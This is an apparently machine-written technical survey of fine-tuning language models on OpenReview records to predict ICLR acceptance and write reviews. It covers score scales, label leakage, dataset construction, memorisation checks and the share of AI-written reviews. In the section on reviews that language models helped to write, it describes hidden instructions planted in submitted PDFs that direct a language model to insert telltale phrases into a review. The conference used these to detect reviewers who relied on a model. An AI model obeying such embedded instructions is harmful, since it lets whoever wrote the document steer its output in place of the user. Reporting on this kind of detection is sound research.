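# Training reviewer models on OpenReview decisions: methods, accuracy and what the models learn

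## What conference review records contain and what models are trained to predict

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which select papers by peer review. Several researchers comment on and score each submission, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends accepting or rejecting it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) runs this process on OpenReview, a website that hosts the submissions, reviews and discussion. ICLR makes nearly all of this material public, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Few conferences do the same. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) checked what the main venues release and found that NeurIPS and ICML, ICLR's closest counterparts, publish rejected papers only when the authors opt in, or not at all.

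The ICLR record pairs each paper with a known decision, so researchers use it to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Some build review generators, which write a review of a paper, usually with scores and a recommendation. Others build acceptance predictors, which output only accept or reject, or a probability of acceptance.

### One submission, from deadline to decision

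The most recent complete round is ICLR 2026. Under ICLR's author guide, authors had to upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text by 24 September 2025, and could not edit it until the reviews came out. Reviewers had about three weeks in October to write. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asked them to summarize the claimed contribution, list strong and weak points, give a recommendation with one or two key reasons, and write questions for the authors. In recent years the review form has also included an overall rating, the reviewer's confidence, and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution.

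The reviews went up publicly on OpenReview on 11 November, without the reviewers' names. The schedule then allowed three weeks of public discussion, during which authors could reply to the reviews (the rebuttal) and upload a revised paper of up to ten pages, with the changes marked. Any logged-in user could comment under their own name, and reviewers could change the text and ratings of their reviews.

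After that the discussion goes private. Reviewers and the area chair may meet online to discuss borderline papers. The reviewers then give a final recommendation, and the area chair writes the meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and gives the recommendation on which the decision rests. After decisions come out in January, OpenReview reveals the authors' names and keeps the reviews, comments and links to the submitted versions online, whether or not the paper was accepted. Papers withdrawn after the deadline also stay online, in a separate section. The ICLR 2027 guidelines keep these steps but allow only two weeks of public discussion and set the decision date as 9 December 2026.

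Konan and colleagues write the whole sequence as a chain:

X₀ → Y₁ → Y₂ → X_reb → R → Y₃ → Z

X₀ is the first version of the paper, Y₁ the initial reviews, Y₂ the rebuttal, X_reb the revised paper, R the revised reviews, Y₃ the meta-review and Z the decision. An author who wants a forecast before submitting needs the probability of Z given X₀. Konan and colleagues instead predict Z from X_reb, because it is the anonymous version that OpenReview most reliably preserves, but X_reb may already include improvements made in response to the reviews. The usable versions differ by year, which has to be dealt with when building the training set.

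The ICLR 2026 records contain only the scores reviewers gave before the discussion, whereas scores from other years include any changes made after the rebuttal. ICLR reported that on 27 November 2025 the organisers learned of a fault in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and of a circulating file with such details for over ten thousand submissions. Outsiders were already harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their state before it began, and assigned every paper a new area chair, who had to judge where the discussion would have led. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) found that acceptance followed reviewer opinion much as in earlier years, which is reassuring about the decisions.

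The same retrospective reports 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews and 5,355 accepted papers. ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions, but it accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. Most of the difference comes from the 5,042 papers whose authors withdrew them. Researchers who cite a natural acceptance rate of about 30% at ICLR are counting withdrawn papers as failures, so a dataset that excludes those papers has a noticeably higher rate.

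### Ratings and what an average score means

The rating scale has changed several times. Konan and colleagues list four permitted values in 2020, ten in 2021 and six from 2022 onward. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) gives the six values used from 2022 to 2025 as 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (marginally reject), 6 (marginally accept), 8 (accept) and 10 (strong accept). The 2021 scale included a 4 ("Ok but not good enough") and a 7 (a good paper), neither of which was an option in 2022. An average of 6.5 can therefore mean slightly different things in different years, and Konan and colleagues convert ratings into a paper's percentile rank within its year before comparing them.

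Within a given year, the average rating is a strong predictor of the decision. Wen used ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2024 for training and 10,512 from 2025 for testing, and found that a single rule, accept if the average rating exceeds 5.8, matched the outcome for 90.65% of the test papers. The best of several trained models, a small neural network that also used only the ratings, reached 91.00%. The rule predicts rejection for a paper rated 6, 6, 6 and 5, which averages 5.75, but acceptance if the last reviewer raises the 5 to a 6.

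That 91% somewhat overstates how well the rule works. Wen counted papers withdrawn after review as rejected. They made up roughly 2,900 of the 7,813 rejections in the 2025 data, and many probably had hopeless scores. Near the cutoff, the rule's accuracy falls to about 50%. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that middling scores were similarly uninformative in the records from 2017 to 2025. Accepted papers averaged about 6.44, but ICLR accepted 32.7% of papers averaging between 5 and 6, not far below the 38.9% acceptance rate across their data, so an average in that range is little help in predicting the decision.

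Decisions depend on more than the mean rating. Wen examined rejected papers that text-based models had predicted would be accepted. Their ratings averaged 5.63 and tended to consist of several favourable scores and one very low one, a pattern Wen calls a veto effect. Jung and colleagues found a related pattern among papers averaging above 6, where reviewers were more divided over the rejected ones. They also found that for papers with low or middling scores, faster and longer author replies were associated with acceptance. The replies may not have caused the acceptances, since authors have more reason to write when their reviewers seem open to persuasion. Even so, a model that reads only the paper lacks some of the information associated with the decision.

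### The possible targets

A model builder can choose any link of the chain as the thing to predict.

| Target | What the model outputs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review text | A full written review | The wording is often kinder than the verdict |
| Individual scores | One reviewer's rating, or marks for aspects such as soundness | Reviewers of the same paper disagree |
| Mean score | One number per paper | The scale changes between years |
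| Decision | Accept or reject, or a probability | Each paper supplies only one bit of information |
| Ranking of pairs | Which of two papers did better | An order alone sets no cutoff for acceptance |

In Wen's experiments, models that read the reviews without the ratings reached at most 81% accuracy, ten points below the ratings alone. Wen attributes the gap to politeness, since even the reviews of rejected papers contain more positive words than negative ones. The models' limitations may also explain part of it. The best text result came from a general-purpose language model with no training on ICLR decisions, and GPT-5, another such model, reached only 86% when given only the ratings, worse than the 5.8 rule. Still, a review generator that closely imitates human reviews will also imitate their politeness, so its text may be a poor guide to its verdict.

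When comparing models' accuracy, their input matters as much as their prediction target. Wen's models use the reviewers' scores or comments, so reviewers have already done the hard part of the judging. Konan and colleagues' models use only the paper, and the best one predicts 68% of ICLR decisions correctly on a test set where guessing would get 50%. That 68% is not directly comparable with Wen's 91% because the tasks are different.

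### From PeerRead to fine-tuned language models

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public dataset for this work. It contained 14,784 papers and 10,770 reviews, but full ICLR records for only 427 submissions, all from 2017. Most of the other papers were preprints, which the team labelled "probably-rejected" if they found no matching paper at a top venue. Kang and colleagues set two tasks: predicting acceptance from a paper, and predicting aspect scores such as clarity or originality from the review, the paper or both.

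Kang and colleagues predicted acceptance using simple classifiers on countable features of the text. On ICLR papers the best reached 65.3% accuracy, against 57.6% for always predicting rejection. They set aside about 5% of each section for testing, so the ICLR test set held a few dozen papers at most, and the gain comes from only a handful of them. They then removed one feature at a time. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points when they removed whether a paper had an appendix, by 3.8 when they removed the number of theorems, and by 3.5 when they removed a check for "state of the art" in the abstract. They acknowledged that such a model cannot assess the work itself, and concluded that its features either correlate with strong papers or bias the reviewers, but they could not tell which.

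In 275 reviews from ACL 2017, a language-processing conference, the overall recommendation correlated at 0.59 with the score for substance (the amount of work), 0.42 with clarity, 0.08 with originality and 0.01 with soundness. A model could therefore have matched those recommendations without learning much about soundness. The sample is small and unrepresentative, however, because it includes only reviews that authors and reviewers volunteered.

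Over the following years, researchers mostly changed the architecture. *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* (2026) lists networks that use the sentiment of reviews (2018 and 2019), a hierarchical attention network that reached 65.33% (2022) and transformer models (2023). Some of the reported progress is hard to interpret because of possible label leakage. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021) points out that PeerRead's ICLR section files the meta-reviews, which state the final decision, among the ordinary reviews. A classifier that is given the meta-reviews has access to the decision it is supposed to predict, and later users of the dataset did not always mention whether they had removed them.

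Large language models could take longer inputs and write fluently, which led to models that generate reviews. Konan and colleagues list Reviewer2 (2024), OpenReviewer (2025), DeepReview (2025) and ReviewRL (2025). Their own PaperScorer (2026) returns to PeerRead's first task with far more data. It is trained only on the decision, not on reviews.

### Training and measurement terms

Supervised fine-tuning shows a pretrained model an input together with the desired output and adjusts the model's weights so that this output becomes more probable, over thousands of such pairs. For a review generator the desired output is a review. For PaperScorer it is the single word Accept or Reject, and the model's probabilities for the two words yield a score:

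p_accept = P(Accept) / (P(Accept) + P(Reject))

In reinforcement learning, the model assesses the same paper several times without a reference text to copy. A rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. In Konan and colleagues' version, an attempt receives 0.8 for the right decision and 0.2 for following the required format, and the model can reason at length before it answers.

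Measuring the result takes more care than it seems to, because most papers fail. In PeerRead's section of artificial-intelligence preprints, always answering reject was right 92.1% of the time, and the trained classifier managed 92.6%. Many researchers therefore use a balanced test set, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, on which a constant answer scores 50%. They also report accept recall and reject recall, the shares of accepted and of rejected papers that the model labels correctly. In Konan and colleagues' tests GPT-5.5 scored 63.4% from images of the pages and 64.4% from the extracted text, which looks like a tie. From images, though, it caught 87% of the accepted papers and 40% of the rejected ones; from text, 65% and 64%. At a real conference with acceptance rate π, the accuracy would be

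π × accept recall + (1 − π) × reject recall

With π at 30% that comes to about 54% from images and 64% from text. Rejecting everything would score 70%.

AUC measures how well a model ranks papers, regardless of where the cutoff for acceptance is set. It is the chance that a randomly drawn accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly drawn rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model can rank papers fairly well and still make poor decisions if its cutoff is badly placed. GPT-5.5 running as a coding agent accepted only 10% of the balanced test papers and was 55.3% accurate, yet its AUC was 0.667, close to the 0.681 of the plain text version.

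A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the papers it gives a 70% chance of acceptance are accepted. Calibration is useful but weak on its own, since a model that predicts 30% for every ICLR paper is nearly calibrated but gives authors no information about their own papers. Calibration also depends on the mix of papers. A model calibrated on a balanced set will overestimate the chance of acceptance at a real conference unless its predictions are corrected for the lower acceptance rate.

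### What a decision mixes together

All these measures compare a model's predictions with decisions, which depend on the quality of the research, venue preference (a conference's systematic leaning towards certain topics, methods or styles) and the luck of the reviewer draw. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2014 submissions to two separate committees, they disagreed on more than a quarter of them. PeerRead's appendix feature could reflect any of the three causes. Careful researchers may write more appendices, ICLR reviewers may like to see them, or the pattern may be due to chance in a few dozen test papers. Higher accuracy would rule out chance but would not distinguish between the other two explanations, because a model gains just as much accuracy from learning a conference's preferences as from recognising good work.

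## Building a training set without leaking the decision

An acceptance predictor can score well without learning anything about research quality or venue preference if the files of accepted papers differ from those of rejected ones. For example, if only accepted papers include author names, a model can predict the decision from whether names are present. Researchers call this label leakage. It can enter at any step of building a dataset: choosing venues, choosing a version of each paper, removing identifying material, assigning labels, balancing the two classes, and splitting the papers into training and test sets.

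### Choosing venues

A training set needs rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which leaves few conferences to choose from. *Re2* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with fifteen earlier ones, ten of which draw on ICLR alone. Broader collections also draw most heavily on ICLR. The corpus in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) has 16,011 papers from ICLR's main conference and 5,570 from NeurIPS's, while the largest entry from any other conference has 229.

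NeurIPS is as large as ICLR but makes different records public. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its guidelines for reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers that reviews of accepted papers become public after the decisions, and that rejected papers' authors may choose to publish theirs. NeurIPS had the same rule in 2025. *neurips 2024 statistics*, a page on the conference-data site Paper Copilot, carries a warning that it may show fewer rejections than there were.

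The authors who opt in to making their NeurIPS rejections public are unlikely to be a random sample. Someone whose paper narrowly missed acceptance, or who thinks the reviews were unfair, has more reason to publish their reviews than someone whose paper three reviewers strongly criticized. If so, the public rejects are stronger than the typical NeurIPS reject, and a model trained on them learns a distorted acceptance threshold.

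Mixing venues that publish different shares of their rejects creates another problem, because the venue then predicts the label. In Re2, which covers 45 conferences and workshops, two general-purpose models that accepted every test paper were right 60.19% of the time. About 60% of those papers had therefore been accepted, roughly twice ICLR's natural acceptance rate, probably because many of the venues publish few rejects. A model trained on such a mixture can gain accuracy by recognising a conference's page template and accepting every paper from a venue that doesn't publish its rejects.

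Konan and colleagues avoided this by taking only ICLR papers from OpenReview. The drawback is that their main dataset reflects only one conference's preferences.

### Choosing the version of each paper

OpenReview may hold several versions of a paper: the initial submission, the revision uploaded during the discussion, and the final, camera-ready version with the authors' names. The reviews are based on the initial submission. If a reviewer complains that an experiment is missing and the authors add it, a review generator trained on the original review and the revised paper learns to criticise papers for lacking things they contain.

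Zhang and colleagues therefore require every paper to be the initial submission, a requirement they call consistency. From each paper's revision history, they took the last version before the conference's submission deadline for that year. They started with 68 conferences and ended with 19,926 papers and 70,668 reviews. They judge that most of the fifteen earlier datasets cannot guarantee that their papers are initial submissions.

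For an acceptance predictor the revised version is easier to defend, because the area chair could read it before recommending a decision. It is also often the only choice. Konan and colleagues checked which versions remain public for each ICLR year:

| ICLR year | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | Initial, revised and camera-ready | Initial and revised |
| 2024 | Camera-ready only | Revised |
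| 2025 | Revised and camera-ready | Revised |
| 2026 | Revised (downloaded before camera-ready versions appeared) | Revised |

If this audit is right, nobody can now apply the Re2 criterion to ICLR papers after 2023. The later years hold a large part of the data because ICLR has grown. Konan and colleagues chose the revised version for all years except 2024, which they dropped.

Revised papers may carry traces of the review discussion. ICLR asks authors to mark their changes, and some page images in the PaperScorer dataset show the new passages in colour. If authors revise more when their reviewers seem persuadable, the amount of coloured text is a clue to the outcome. Only a model that reads page images can use this clue, and on ICLR papers the image model was 2.3 points more accurate than the text model (68.3% against 66.0%). Coloured text cannot fully explain this advantage, because Konan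 and colleagues found a similar gap on arXiv preprints, which they recompiled from source and which contain no such markings.

### Removing identity and formatting clues

Konan and colleagues ran every paper through MinerU, a program that converts PDFs into structured text, and removed page headers, line numbers, author details, acknowledgements, code links, and everything from the references onward. They deleted these parts from the text version and painted over them in white in the page images.

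They then measured how often six kinds of trace appear in accepted and in rejected papers, both in their own data and in two earlier collections. One is the ICLR 2022 set for the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. The other belongs to DeepReview, the review generator from 2025. The table covers four of the six traces and leaves out two that concern the authors' affiliations (each cell gives the percentage of accepted papers, then of rejected papers):

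| Trace | AI Scientist 2022 | DeepReview 2024 | DeepReview 2025 | Raw ICLR 2024 | PaperScorer's ICLR years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author names | 100.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LaTeX or Markdown source | 0.0 / 0.0 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 |
| Acknowledgements | 74.5 / 2.8 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 73.9 / 1.7 | 0.92 / 1.73 |
| Code link in abstract | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

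The AI Scientist dataset combines camera-ready versions of accepted papers with anonymous versions of rejected ones. On a balanced sample from it, a rule that accepts every paper showing author names would be right 99.7% of the time.

The DeepReview figures for 2024 are less extreme but perhaps more dangerous, because a leak of that size could be mistaken for a real result. Some of the DeepReview texts retain commands from LaTeX, the typesetting language used to write most of these papers. A rule that accepted only the papers with these commands would be right about 69% of the time on a balanced sample. PaperScorer achieves roughly the same accuracy on clean data, so a result in the high sixties means little until someone has checked the files. The LaTeX probably comes from arXiv, which stores papers' source code. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted a higher share of papers posted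 on arXiv than of other papers, so a dataset that uses arXiv source where it exists will contain LaTeX for a larger share of accepted papers than of rejected ones.

Deep Paper Gestalt (2018), an early attempt to predict acceptance from a paper's appearance, had a similar flaw. It compared accepted papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, with workshop papers used in place of rejected submissions. Workshop papers are shorter and have different headers, so a model could separate the two groups by those features alone.

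Masking author details may not remove every trace of the decision. Konan and colleagues tried to make ICLR 2024 usable by masking the names, affiliations and links in the camera-ready papers, but their image model remained suspiciously accurate on that year. The average height at which the introduction begins on the page was about the same for accepted and rejected papers in every other year, but differed in 2024. A masked author block still takes up space on the page. Masking mostly worked for the text model, but they excluded the year from both training and testing. Other datasets that use these papers need the same check, including Review-5k, which consists entirely of ICLR 2024 submissions.

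An audit like this checks only for traces that someone has thought of, and the six it covers do not include the coloured revisions. Suspiciously high accuracy in one year revealed the 2024 problem, so comparing accuracy across years is a useful second test.

### Assigning labels

ICLR publishes its decisions, but many papers never receive one because their authors withdraw them. Wen dropped papers that ICLR rejected without review or that authors withdrew before seeing any reviews, and counted later withdrawals as rejections. Konan and colleagues excluded all withdrawn papers. On Wen's raw counts for 2025 (3,704 accepted, 4,942 rejected and 2,956 withdrawn), the acceptance rate is 32% if withdrawn papers count as rejections and 43% if they are excluded. A model that always predicted rejection would be 68% accurate in the first case and 57% in the second.

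A training set can count withdrawn papers as rejections or leave them out. Most papers withdrawn after bad reviews would presumably have been rejected, so leaving them out removes many of the weakest papers. But a withdrawal is the authors' decision, not the venue's, and some authors may have withdrawn a decent paper to send it elsewhere. A dataset that keeps withdrawn papers as a separate category lets its users try both options.

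The changes in ICLR's rating scale matter when researchers use ratings as targets or filters. Wen kept the raw numbers, while Konan and colleagues convert them to yearly ranks. Researchers who pool venues need some conversion, because a 6 is the top score at ICML 2026 but only "marginally accept" on the ICLR scale of 2022 to 2025.

Konan and colleagues also tried using the ranks to clean their labels. They kept only accepted papers in the top 40% by rating and rejected papers in the bottom 40%, reasoning that decisions near the middle are mostly noise. With training data up to 2025, this raised the image model's accuracy on 2025 papers by 1.6 points. When they added papers from 2026, the benefit disappeared and three of the four results got worse. The filtering may have helped so little because it also removed the borderline papers that a model most needs to train on.

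### Inferring rejections from arXiv

To cover conferences other than ICLR, Konan and colleagues built a second dataset from arXiv, which has papers from every major conference but no record of rejections. They began with 434,579 machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2026 and downloaded the LaTeX source of nearly all of them. Authors usually format a paper with the style file of the conference they are submitting to, so the source shows which venue they were targeting. The researchers kept papers with a recognisable style file, removed workshop and short papers, and recompiled the remaining papers in the venue's anonymous review format.

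They then searched for each paper's title in published conference lists. They labeled a paper an accept if its title appeared, and an implied reject if it used a conference's style file but appeared in no list. PeerRead used the same idea to label preprints "probably-rejected", though the style file is better evidence that a paper was meant for a particular venue. After balancing, the dataset held 83,656 papers from NeurIPS, CVPR, AAAI, ICLR, ICML and other venues.

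Some implied rejects were never rejected. The authors may have used the style file without submitting, changed the title after acceptance, or still been waiting for a decision when the download ended on 1 May 2026. Real rejects are also missing. Jung and colleagues could match only about half of ICLR submissions to an arXiv paper.

Some evidence suggests that the labels are reasonable. Konan and colleagues trained an image model on ICLR papers, with no implied rejects in the training data, and ran it on 105 ICLR papers from the arXiv set. It rejected 69.5% of the implied rejects, close to its 67.4% rejection rate for genuine rejects on OpenReview. The sample is small and comes from one venue, so it is weak evidence about the labels for other venues.

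A larger worry is that the arXiv versions of accepted papers were typically uploaded after the review, when the authors had had a chance to add the experiments their reviewers asked for. An implied reject may be the draft as first submitted. Recompiling makes the two look alike but doesn't remove the extra content.

The dates also differ. Konan and colleagues balanced the arXiv papers by venue but not by year. In a simple statistical model based on countable features, a high share of citations from 2024 or later raised the predicted chance of acceptance for ICLR papers and lowered it for arXiv papers. Recent preprints have had less time to appear in a conference list, so the model may partly be detecting how new a paper is.

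PaperScorer's best accuracy is 77% on arXiv and 68% on ICLR. More training data explains part of the difference, since the image model scored 71.5% when trained on an arXiv set about as large as the ICLR one. Differences in version and date could explain some of the rest. The AAAI results should also be read with caution, because PaperScorer was close to 90% accurate there while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were near chance. Konan and colleagues showed that length was not the reason, but a fine-tuned model that outperforms much larger ones by so much may be relying on something in the files that has little to do with the research.

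### Balancing accepted and rejected papers

Most submissions are rejected, so a model trained on the natural mix of decisions learns to favour rejection. When Konan and colleagues trained this way on ICLR, the text model's accept recall was 34.5 points below its reject recall. On the full arXiv mix, the gap reached 49.8 points. Moving the accept/reject cutoff after training did not reliably fix this. With a cutoff tuned on a separate set of ICLR papers, the text model's accept recall was 27.9 points above its reject recall. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers reduced the gap to 6.6 points for the text model and 1.8 for the image model.

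The ICLR data was balanced within each year, because otherwise a year with an unusually high acceptance rate would teach the model to favour the topics fashionable at the time. Balancing removed many rejected papers and reduced the set from about 40,000 submissions to 24,888, of which 9,879 are from 2026.

Correcting the model's probabilities for a real conference's lower acceptance rate is simple. If p is the model's probability on balanced data and π is the conference's acceptance rate, the corrected probability q satisfies

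log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(π / (1 − π))

The last term is zero when half the papers are accepted and negative when fewer are. At a 30% acceptance rate, it lowers a predicted 70% chance of acceptance to 50%, and a predicted 50% to 30%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of papers. It assumes that the accepted and rejected papers in the balanced set are typical of their groups.

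That assumption roughly holds for PaperScorer. Konan and colleagues used the recalls from the balanced test to predict accuracy at the natural acceptance rate, then measured it directly. On ICLR, the image model's accuracy was 65.6% against a predicted 68.0%, and the text model's was 64.1% against 67.2%. On arXiv, the predictions were within about one point. The balanced ICLR test therefore slightly overstates accuracy, but the error is small compared with those caused by leaks in the older datasets.

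### Splitting the data and checking what the model already knows

Konan and colleagues randomly assigned 85% of each dataset to training, 5% to tuning and 10% to testing. For ICLR, they did this within each combination of year and decision. They report accuracy on the most recent years of the test portion, so the model has trained on other papers from the same conference rounds. Wen's split is closer to forecasting because it holds back the latest year for testing. A random split is a narrower test, and it has an added risk of leakage because authors often resubmit rejected papers, so an early version can end up in the training set and a later one in the test set.

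The base model can also leak decisions, because the web text it was trained on may include OpenReview pages and lists of accepted papers. Konan and colleagues built PaperScorer on Qwen2.5, an older open model from Alibaba, because it was plausibly released before the ICLR 2025 decisions were public. When they retrained the text model on the newer Qwen3, whose training data could have included those decisions, accuracy was 65% instead of 66%. Avoiding the newer model therefore does not seem to have reduced accuracy.

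They could not choose a training cutoff for the commercial models they compared against. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, well after the ICLR 2025 decisions, so they tested its memory on 200 papers from each dataset. They asked in five ways whether it remembered a paper's outcome: from the title, from the title and abstract, as a multiple-choice question, from the sentence following the abstract, and with a prompt worded as if it could search the web. They also gave it a title and asked for the abstract.

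Given only the title, GPT-5.5 answered that it remembered the decision for 30% of the ICLR 2025 papers but only 7% of those from 2026, as expected from its cutoff. It answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it said it remembered. After adjusting for this bias, its answers were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing. It could not reproduce the abstracts at all.

Konan and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the model's ordinary predictions on papers it recognised and papers it did not. If the model were drawing on remembered decisions, it should have been more accurate on the papers it recognised. On ICLR, it was 58% accurate on 121 recognised papers and 65% accurate on 78 others. On arXiv, the figures were 67% and 66%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

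This is decent evidence that memory does not explain GPT-5.5's score on ICLR. The evidence is weaker for the oldest arXiv papers, those from 2024. The decisions GPT-5.5 claimed for them were right between 66% and 83% of the time, depending on the question, and it failed to recognise only 6 of the 63 papers, too few for a comparison. A model might also have learned something about a paper's reputation without being able to report it. A base model older than the test decisions is still the safer choice for training a new model, but each new generation makes that harder.

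### Reviews that language models helped to write

A newer problem for researchers who train on review text is that other language models now write some of it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified over 21% of about 75,000 ICLR 2026 reviews as generated by a language model and a further 39% as partly generated or edited by one. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites the 21% as an industry estimate that has not been peer reviewed.

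The newest figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment run with the organisers of ICML 2026. Some reviewers were banned from using language models. Others could use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Pangram's detector classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the looser policy. The remaining reviews range from those drafted entirely by a language model to those with model-polished sentences, so their share corresponds to the combined 60% at ICLR, not the 21%.

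Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human-written reviews as machine-written if a language model had polished them. In their own anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. The detector's figure was nearly half, but some reviewers may not have admitted it and others may not have replied to the survey. Hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs, which told a language model to include two odd phrases in the review, caught only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. They could only catch reviewers who had uploaded the PDF and left the phrases in. The true share probably lies between the survey's figure and the detector's.

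The experiment is fairly reassuring for models trained on decisions. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers from the looser policy to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Since many reviewers ignored the rules, this comparison measures the effect of the policy and would understate any effect of the AI tools themselves. Russo Latona and colleagues reported in *The AI Review Lottery* (2025) that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates, so it is still unsettled whether the tools affect decisions.

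Reviews written by language models are a bigger problem for review generators. A model trained on the ICLR 2026 reviews would partly learn to imitate other language models, and it would score higher for doing so if it were evaluated against those reviews. Filtering with a detector would also remove reviews by people who only asked for help with their English, who are not a random sample of reviewers. Older reviews avoid most of the problem but reflect older topics and standards.

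### Licence and consent

NeurIPS tells reviewers in advance that it will publish their reviews of accepted papers anonymously. For rejected papers, the authors, not the reviewers, decide whether the reviews become public. Even when text is public, its licence determines whether a researcher may copy it into a dataset, redistribute it or train a commercial model on it. That licence may differ between a paper and its reviews, and between venues.

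Some earlier projects asked for consent first, as PeerRead did for its small set of ACL reviews. Conferences also distinguish between using a language model and training one. ICML 2026's looser policy let reviewers upload submissions only to tools that do not train on what users enter. Authors insisted on the full ban on language models in reviewing for 29.4% of main-track papers. Those papers were still confidential, so the figure does not measure objections to training on a public archive, but it suggests researchers should not take consent for granted.

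Authors who post a preprint have not disclosed whether a conference rejected it. Publishing a list of implied rejects makes that information public, and the list is sometimes wrong. Releasing only the code that builds the list would reduce the harm but make results harder to reproduce.

### Checking a published dataset

Someone deciding whether to use an existing dataset can test most of this in an afternoon:

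- Compare the yearly counts with the conference's own. Wen's data has 859 accepted papers for ICLR 2021, while the official figure in the same table is 1,027.
- Find out which version of each paper the dataset contains. For training on reviews, apply the Re2 criterion: the last version before the submission deadline. For predicting decisions, accepted and rejected papers should at least come from the same stage.
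- Count names, acknowledgements, code links and leftover source code separately for accepted and rejected papers. Then see how well a trivial rule based on each one would do.
- Look at accuracy by year and by venue, and treat an unexplained jump as a leak until shown otherwise.
- Check whether "reject" means a formal rejection, a withdrawal or a guess from a missing publication record.
- Work out what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.
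- Search for resubmissions that fall on both sides of the split, and compare the base model's training cutoff with the date of the test decisions.
- For review text, note the year and any estimate of AI involvement, and read the licence for the reviews as well as the one for the papers.

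## Training models that write reviews and scores

A review generator trains on the same records as an acceptance predictor, but it learns from several full reviews per paper instead of a single accept-or-reject decision. Its output is also more useful to an author because it lists weaknesses and questions as well as giving a score.

### Turning reviews into training examples

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The input contains instructions, a blank review form and the text of a paper. The desired output is one reviewer's completed form, including the scores. Training lowers the loss

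L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the real review. The sum normally covers only the review's tokens, so the model learns to write the review and not the paper. After training, the model writes one token at a time and fills in the rating as it would any other word.

The rating is only one or two tokens among hundreds, so it contributes little to the loss, and a model can lower the loss mostly by getting better at ordinary review prose. The same paper also appears several times in the training set, each time with a different review and often a different rating as the target. No single output can match them all, so the model lowers the loss most by learning how common each rating and complaint is for similar papers.

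Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) followed this recipe on a large scale in *OpenReviewer*. They collected 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, starting with the 2022 conferences, and used the earliest public version of each paper. For some venues that version shows the authors' names, so label leakage is possible. They dropped the appendices, removed the longest and shortest papers and reviews, and kept only reviews whose writers reported high confidence. That left about 79,000 reviews.

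Their instructions describe the reviewer's role, give guidelines adapted from ICLR's 2024 reviewer guide, and include the venue's review form. Because the form is part of the input, a user can change its headings or rating scale. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and updated all its weights in three passes over the data. Training took 34 hours on 64 A100 graphics processors.

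### Matching the severity of human reviewers

Idahl and Ahmadi tested OpenReviewer on 400 held-out papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, alongside the general-purpose models of the time. Every model received the same instructions and wrote one review per paper. They converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 10 and compared them with the human ones:

| Reviewer | Average rating | Matches at least one human rating | Average distance from the paper's mean human rating |
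|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | – | – |
| OpenReviewer (8B) | 5.4 | 55.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 23.8% | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 15.5% | 2.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.9 | 11.5% | 3.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 8.1 | 14.0% | 2.95 |

The general-purpose models of 2024 rated papers far too generously. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.3 points above the human ones, which accounts for nearly all of its error of 2.34. Fine-tuning removed this bias on average, but it is less clear whether OpenReviewer also learned to tell good papers from bad ones. Subtracting a constant from every GPT-4o rating would have removed much of its error without any training.

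The human ratings had a spread of 1.2, presumably the standard deviation. If they are roughly bell-shaped, a program that rates every paper 5.4 has an average error of about 1.2 × √(2/π), or 0.96, the same as OpenReviewer's. OpenReviewer may well order papers better than this program does, but showing that would require a correlation with the human ratings, not just an average error. The matching rate is also lenient, because several different ratings count as a match when a paper's reviewers disagree.

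To assess the text, Idahl and Ahmadi gave GPT-4o a paper's human reviews and asked which of two generated reviews agreed with them more. OpenReviewer's reviews won 60% of comparisons against GPT-4o's and 76% against Llama-3.1-70B's. They acknowledge that this method treats similarity to human reviews as a measure of quality, although nobody checks human reviews very closely.

### Simulating a panel of reviewers

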